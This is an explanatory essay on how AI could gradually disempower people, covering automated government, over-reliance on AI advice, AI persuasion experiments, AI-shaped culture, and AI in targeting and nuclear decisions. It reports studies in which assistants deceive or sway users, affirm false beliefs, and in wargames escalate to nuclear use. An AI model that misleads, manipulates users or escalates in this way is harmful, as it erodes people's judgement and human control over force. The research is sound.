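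Even rulers who don't want to oppress anyone would have reasons to automate government work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, as long as they stay under control, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or defy a superior for reasons of conscience. Citizens would welcome some of this, because officials who can use their discretion to show mercy can also use it to demand bribes or harass minorities. The loss of human conscience would become apparent only when a government gave an order that decent officials would have refused. Developers could build AI officials to refuse such orders too, but whoever wrote their instructions would then decide which orders they refused.

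AI systems already help to draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that they could also write legislation, interpret it and decide cases. Human drafters keep laws fairly short partly because other people have to read and apply them. Drafters who used AI would have less reason to keep them short. A planning code could set a separate rule for every building in a city, and each rule might be sensible even though nobody could understand the whole code.

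If laws become too complex for people to follow without AI, AI could also explain them. Most people can't read a tax code now, and a free AI adviser might serve them better than a lawyer they can't afford. The adviser could help a person find out what she owes, but it would help less if she thought the rule itself was unjust, because she would have to persuade other people who also couldn't follow it without AI. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about oversight. A committee can question an official, but if an AI system's reasoning is too complex for people to review, the committee may need another AI system to review it.

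Governments had automated parts of this work before AI agents existed. In the second half of the 2010s, Australia used a scheme known as "Robodebt" to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what she had reported every two weeks. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported nothing. The government then demanded repayment and left her to prove the error. Before the scheme, staff had usually checked such cases themselves.

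Robodebt used simple arithmetic, but it removed the officials who might have noticed that the arithmetic was wrong. Its victims could still fight back, and the government dropped the method in 2019 in the face of court challenges. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Australians were still able to revise the arrangement, though it took them several years.

Human Rights Watch documented in 2018 and 2019 how police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a central platform that combined data from checkpoints, cameras and other sources to flag people for investigation. Those people had no independent court to appeal to. The platform made each officer more effective, but the state still needed officers to visit, question and detain the people it flagged.

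### When revolt is a credible threat

People who cannot vote a government out can sometimes still threaten it. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they face a serious threat to their survival and otherwise keep most of it.

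The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, gives a simple condition for when such a threat is credible. A rich elite holds power and receives a share $\theta$ of all income. The other citizens can revolt. In the model, a revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a fraction $\mu$ of what the economy can produce, and the citizens divide the rest equally. If total income is $\bar{y}$ and citizens make up a fraction $1-\delta$ of the population, each of them gains from a revolt when

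$$\frac{(1-\mu)\,\bar{y}}{1-\delta} > \frac{(1-\theta)\,\bar{y}}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \theta > \mu.$$

Citizens gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income, $\theta$, is larger than the share the revolt would destroy, $\mu$. When $\theta \le \mu$, the elite faces no threat of revolt and never shares anything.

AI could raise both numbers. Automation raises $\theta$ if a small group owns the machines. AI policing raises $\mu$ if it makes a revolt longer and more destructive. The following figures are invented, with a total income of 100 before any revolt.

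| Situation | $\theta$ | $\mu$ | Citizens' income without revolt | Citizens' income after revolt | Credible threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Automation only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| AI policing only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | No |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.7 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Both, with stronger policing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 | No |

In the model, whether AI would make rulers safer depends on which of two opposing effects grows faster. Better policing protects rulers, but citizens who have lost most of their income have less to lose by rebelling.

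In practice, surveillance would probably do more to make revolts fail than to make them destructive. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability $p$ and leaves the citizens with nothing if it fails. It then pays, on average, when

$$p > \frac{1-\theta}{1-\mu}.$$

With $\mu$ at 0.4, citizens who receive half of all income would revolt only if their chance of success were above 83%. The threshold falls to 33% if they receive a fifth, and to about 8% if they receive a twentieth. In theory, then, an elite that took almost all income would need nearly perfect policing.

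Real people are likely to be more cautious than the formula implies, because it treats income as the only thing at stake, while a failed rebel may lose her life. It also considers only the citizens' *share*. Under relative disempowerment, that share could be tiny while people lived comfortably, and few comfortable people would risk prison for a bigger one. The threat of revolt may therefore protect people better against destitution than against losing control.

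Surveillance could also stop people from organising. In Acemoglu's full model, citizens can act together only some of the time, and the elite shares income only at those times. Citizens know this, so they have little reason to trust promises made under pressure. If opportunities to act together became rarer, citizens would have even less reason to trust the promises, and more reason to revolt when they could. But if surveillance prevented citizens from ever acting together, the elite would not have to offer them anything.

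Acemoglu uses this problem to explain why elites extended the vote. Citizens who are strong today but expect to be weak tomorrow want something that will outlast their strength, and the right to vote can give them that. People in today's democracies already have the vote, but the basic version of his model assumes that democracy is irreversible once granted, so it cannot show whether the vote would survive if AI permanently removed the threat behind it. Acemoglu's own examples include Argentina, which alternated between democracy and coups in the twentieth century.

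## How people hand their judgement to AI systems

Many citizens and officials now ask an AI system before deciding how to vote or what to sign. If they come to depend on its answers, they could keep all their formal powers but use them only to confirm what the system recommends.

### From advice to dependence

Suppose a bank gives a loan officer an AI system that recommends which applicants to accept. At first she reads every file. The recommendations turn out well, so she begins to read only the unusual files, and later only the system's summaries. After a few years she has lost her knack for spotting bad applications, and the junior staff never developed one. She still signs every decision, but if she signs 300 in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each, and competition from faster banks makes it hard for her bank to allow more. She has to write an explanation to reject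 a recommendation but can accept one with a click. When an applicant complains, she can only repeat the system's reasons. An army officer who approves targets from a computer's list could end up in a similar position.

A lot of delegation is reasonable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient and her doctor. The doctor knows far more than she does and controls her access to medicines, so he could easily override what she wants. This is usually fine because medical ethics requires him to act in her interest, and she can refuse treatment or see someone else. The loan officer has no such protection. She can't tell when the system is wrong, and even if she could, the bank would have nobody to do the work instead.

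Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are so selfish, closed-minded and incompetent that not handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He may be right, but someone still has to judge whether the AI is well aligned, and people can't safely leave that judgement to the AI itself.

### Trust and checking

Even experts check advice less carefully once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell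 from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these numbers don't apply directly to a working clinic.

People may trust an AI system without first getting consistently good advice from it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students, always argued for the wrong answer with others, and was right half the time with the rest.

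In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first round and 35% in the fourth. On a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, 61% still accepted its answer. Many realised that it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

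Feedback made a large difference. Across all the experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got feedback followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. In real life, people often lack feedback too, because they ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right. However, the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary assistant that makes honest mistakes may be less convincing.

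AI advice can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. In a third, which charged people for wrong answers and reminded them of this before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

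The loan officer would be in trouble if this happened to her, since she checks a file only when she feels unsure about it. But laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on professionals at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, although it doesn't show what they would have done with bad advice.

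### Does skill fade?

To catch an error, a person has to know how to do at least some of the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. Of these people, 191 had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, which would solve a problem outright if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, this group did worse and was less persistent than the 163 people who had worked alone throughout.

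However, the people who worked alone had just practised on 12 problems, so the gap may mean that people learned less with the assistant, rather than that they lost a skill they already had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a similar finding by Shen and Tamkin that people with access to AI gained less mastery of an unfamiliar code library. The paper warns that none of this evidence establishes a lasting loss of skill.

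How people use AI help also seems to matter. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. But their later performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked. People chose when to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

For an institution, new staff never learning a skill could be as serious as experienced staff forgetting it. A loan officer who trained before AI arrived might keep her skill for decades, but if her juniors never acquire it, the bank loses it when she retires. Losing some skills does little harm. Sharma and colleagues note that people who use satellite navigation are not disempowered by being unable to steer by the stars. They worry about the skills people need to see their situation accurately, work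 out what they value and act on it.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied AI use outside the laboratory, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit and colleagues.

One study of AI conversations calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is different from losing influence over society, since a deluded president is situationally disempowered but still has influence. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to distort beliefs, judgements or actions.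 It separately looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user's regret.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of the pattern | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The AI declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict | None detected |
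| Actions | The AI scripts romantic messages, down to how many hours to wait before replying | 0.018% |

Two AI models classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and kept almost 90% of those it should have kept. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the conversations that Haiku kept as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four factors that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. When the researchers compared Opus with human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating counts as a match even if a person chose "moderate".

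Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, which concerned users' beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The AI seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed with what users already believed. Users asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely pushed back.

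Users also tended to like these conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were low when users showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many regretted it. But they were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. Companies often use people's preferences to train their assistants, which could make the assistants more likely to disempower users. In a small test with artificial prompts, however, one of Anthropic's preference models neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering responses much.

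The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why, because the assistant changed over that period and the people who leave ratings may have changed too.

Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up most of the severe cases involving beliefs. The study could also miss cases, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. It covers only one company's assistant, and because it treats each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time. It also can't show what people would have done without the assistant. For example, someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might have got an equally confident verdict from a friend.

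### Can AI out-argue people?

In most of those conversations, nobody had told the AI to change the user's mind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford tested what happens when somebody gives that instruction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports their four experiments with 6,923 people.

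In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each of them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with the neutral chat.

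| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost to it.

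The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied.

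In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't show that AI could swing an election. Someone who moves from 60 to 70 on a 100-point policy scale may still vote the same way. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, while a real voter can close the window after one message. They were also talking to strangers, and a voter might trust a friend more than a stranger with 37 facts. The comparison here was a neutral chat, but a real campaign would face opponents with their own AI.

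The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

However, the remaining 1.9-point effect came from a single conversation, and many people talk to chatbots every day. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not necessarily spread influence equally. The companies that supply it could still decide which positions it argues for. On the other hand, cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

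### Ideas that no longer need people

Persuasion experiments start with a message that someone wants to spread. Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned with where a society's ideas come from and which ones survive. They include beliefs, practices, values and art in culture, and describe it as evolving, with ideas competing to spread.

Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Useful ideas, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, often spread because the people who adopted them did well. Harmful ideas could also spread, by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the damage was limited. A sect that forbids its members to farm or have children will die out unless it keeps finding recruits, and a country that adopted its rules would soon lose ground to its neighbours.

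A movement hostile to people weakens itself by harming them, because it needs people to spread its ideas. This limit was never strict, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide without dying out first. But AI systems could remove it altogether, because they can write, select and repeat ideas without human help.

Kulveit and colleagues offer "Sydney" as an early and mostly harmless example. Sydney was a moody, sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the texts became training data for later models. Another company's model would adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the example shows that AI can preserve an idea, but not that the idea could persist without human help.

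AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test versions of their content to see which holds people's attention, and AI systems could test far more. Societies have taken decades to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media, and AI could leave people less time to adapt.

The milder outcome might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Human art could likewise flourish while having little effect on society's direction.

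Davidson accepts that culture used to have this limit and that AI could remove it. He objects that people would still be the customers. If they own the AI systems and most of the wealth, they will pay for culture they like, and hardly anyone wants to pay for an ideology that calls for their own death. He also expects some self-correction, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, others will flourish, and the next generation will copy those who flourish. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

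The best reply to the claim that owners' spending keeps AI systems in check is that culture shapes what owners want. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If AI systems produce most of what people read, watch and discuss, those systems will partly shape owners' tastes, so owners' spending can't serve as an independent check on them.

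Davidson sketches how this could happen, trying to make the strongest case for a view he doubts. In his scenario, people who profit from letting AI pursue pointless goals adopt beliefs that excuse it. They come to see the AI's goals as no worse than their own, and they buy AI assistants that play down what humanity is losing. A minority objects, but its share of the economy shrinks each year. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson guesses that if alignment were solved, the disempowerment of everyone would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

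The reply has a weakness too, because culture shaped what people want long before AI. We don't usually conclude that people influenced by parents, priests and advertisers had lost control of their lives. Some wants, such as the wish to stay alive, are also hard for any culture to remove. So it is easier to imagine comfortable owners losing interest in steering society than paying for their own destruction.

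The self-correction Davidson describes also works only when people can see the harm. The ratings Sharma and colleagues collected fit this fairly well, since users rated the assistant lower when they regretted what they had done and higher when it had left them with false beliefs.

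## How control over military decisions could pass to machines

An army officer may have little time to check the targets a computer recommends, because the enemy sets the pace of her work, and her mistakes can kill people. Every other kind of control also depends on control of armed force, because courts and parliaments need someone to enforce their decisions.

### From sensor to strike

Most air strikes go through the same few steps, and AI can do part of the work at each one. For example, a drone films a road, and an analyst notices a truck and tries to work out whose it is. Staff officers compare the truck with other possible targets, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians are nearby. A commander approves the strike, and a crew carries it out.

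| Step | What AI can do | What may be left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sort video, radar signals and intercepted messages | Deciding where to look |
| Target selection | Flag vehicles, buildings or people and rank them | Checking the evidence and removing mistakes |
| Approval | Recommend a weapon and estimate civilian harm | Saying yes or no |
| Use of force | Steer a weapon to its target, or search an area for one | Launching the weapon, limiting where it can go and perhaps calling it off |

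Decision-support systems help with the first three steps. The US programme Project Maven, for example, searches drone footage for possible targets. Autonomous weapons take over the last step. The US Department of Defense defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile battery that fires at whatever its radar classifies as a threat meets this definition, but a drone that follows a tank its pilot has picked does not.

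Nuclear command covers the warning sensors, communications and procedures through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. AI could influence a nuclear decision by shaping what the leader believes is happening and which options she sees, even if it isn't connected to any missile.

Decision-support systems could take as much control away from people as autonomous weapons, which campaigners have concentrated on. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) considered an AI adviser safer than an AI system that acts alone, but warned that people might come to carry out its advice with minimal deliberation. The AI would then effectively control the decisions.

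### What armies have used

Israel's army used AI to compile target lists in Gaza, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* described one such system, Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

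The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, and one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in about five working weeks. In both accounts a person approved the targets, but the accounts differ on how carefully that person checked them.

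In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Qubit reports, some drones have a "last-mile" capability, in which AI steers the final approach. This is useful because a drone that depends on a radio link can miss its target when the enemy jams the link. The pilot can still choose the target, but if the link then fails, the pilot cannot call off the strike, even if a child walks up to the targeted vehicle.

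It is less clear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever attacked people. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not identify anyone killed in this way, and the manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that weapons with autonomous functions have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and that human oversight of them varies.

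### How speed pushes people out

If 100 drones reach a warship within two minutes, and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each one and approve a shot, she can deal with only 12 of them. The navy could add operators, but the attacker can probably add drones more cheaply.

Navies accepted this reasoning long before modern AI. The Phalanx, a gun the US Navy has used since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone approving each shot. The case for autonomy is strongest here because the targets are mostly missiles, few civilians are nearby, and a ship that waited for a person's approval might sink.

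Defensive systems can make fatal mistakes, and a person's approval doesn't always prevent them. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

The pressure to automate grows when the enemy automates too. A commander might prefer that both sides keep people in charge of every attack. But removing hers could help her win if she expects the enemy to keep theirs, and avoid defeat if she doesn't. The hammer manufacturer who had to replace her workers was in a similar position, but a government could regulate both her and her competitor. Two armies at war have no such authority over them, and neither can easily see what software the other is running.

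This argument assumes that fast decisions are also good. Speed doesn't help an army whose machines shoot at its own trucks. Automated forces on both sides of a border could also turn a misread radar signal into an exchange of fire before either government knew about it, and commanders who understood this would have a selfish reason to keep people involved. Commanders can also set limits in advance, for instance by allowing automatic fire only at missiles within a few kilometres of their ship.

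A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader who fears losing her weapons before she can use them has a motive to automate the response. Submarines weaken this motive because an attacker can't easily find them, which lets the leader wait and still retaliate. A government could also give up some control on purpose, to frighten an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

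Some people also support autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and an army can order it to hold fire until someone shoots at it, since losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. A drone that stays on course despite jamming may hit the truck it was aimed at instead of the house behind it. However, these benefits come when the attack is carried out, after the target has been chosen, so they don't help someone put on the target list by mistake.

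Sending machines to fight also keeps soldiers alive, but it makes a government less dependent on willing recruits and on soldiers who could refuse to join a coup.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can advise the people who decide whether to launch a missile. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five such models for military planning.

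Soon afterwards, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each country could send messages to the others and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All five are now long out of date, and one was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

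Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention, which could be a lie. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the original action knew the change was an accident.

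In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Threats of a strategic strike rank higher on his scale and seem to count as crossing the threshold, so actual use may have been less common. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice after it chose a slightly less extreme action. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

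GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In open-ended games it mostly held back and lost every match against another model. In games with a time limit, it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won 75% of them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a test without time pressure would have made GPT-5.2 look much more restrained than it was.

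The results of a newer study look more reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one option from a list, with no opponent and no later turns. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model advised and how alarming the wording was. Each model answered all 9,514 versions five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended threatening to use them.

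The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once could get advice that the same model would reverse if asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and about 10% of those to the United States, although Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

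The gap between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision were independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in 31 decisions would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47.$$

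The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions therefore tended to lose territory, and no victory condition depended on how many people died, so a player who wanted to win had good reason to escalate. GPT-5.2 often held back and lost, so the rules did not determine everything, but they make the absence of concessions less surprising than Payne found it.

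These simulations are weak evidence of how states would behave. A real government includes generals, diplomats and allies who argue with one another, and all of them could die in the war. The models had learned from decades of strategic writing about nuclear weapons and may have been imitating it. None of the three studies gave the same scenarios to human players, so the results can't show that people would have been more careful. Jensen and colleagues do cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. Armies would also give a model their own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it behave better or worse than the standard version.

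### Promises to keep people in charge

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control," a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. States have never agreed on what it means. An officer who approves each target by name after 20 seconds takes part in every attack but may have very little control. Another officer might study a stretch of desert for an hour, confirm that only enemy tanks are there, and launch a drone that picks which one to attack. She probably has more control, even though she approves no particular target. A useful definition would have to account for what the person knew, how much time she had and whether she could stop the attack.

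The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Inspectors would find such rules easier to apply than a test of an officer's thinking. But the rules would not cover software that generates a list of people whom pilots then bomb.

US policy uses a looser phrase than "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some systems that defend ships and bases against fast attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive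 the review when the military need is urgent.

The reviews could stop a reckless project, but the directive has two gaps. It governs weapon systems, so separate software that compiles target lists can fall outside it. It is also department policy, so a later secretary could rewrite it without congressional approval.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024. No state can inspect another's command system to check that it has kept its word, but leaders have a strong interest in keeping this decision for themselves.

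A promise that a person will make the final decision also doesn't cover the people who inform that decision. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, and sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. A government could replace Petrov with an AI system and still truthfully say that a person decides whether to launch. The system might do the job better than most officers, but engineers have very few real alarms to test it on.

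### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

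The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

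Governments that support a ban on autonomous weapons could write a treaty without those that object. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 1997, governments went outside that convention to agree a ban on landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Many members destroyed their stocks, so such a treaty can work without the great powers. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure and be harder to verify. Inspectors can count landmines, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and an army could install the autonomous version after war began.

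### The dispute over Claude

Companies that build AI can also limit its military use, and a dispute in the United States has tested how far. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses." MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No American law bans such weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after review, so a limit to lawful uses would have left the decision to use them almost entirely to the Pentagon.

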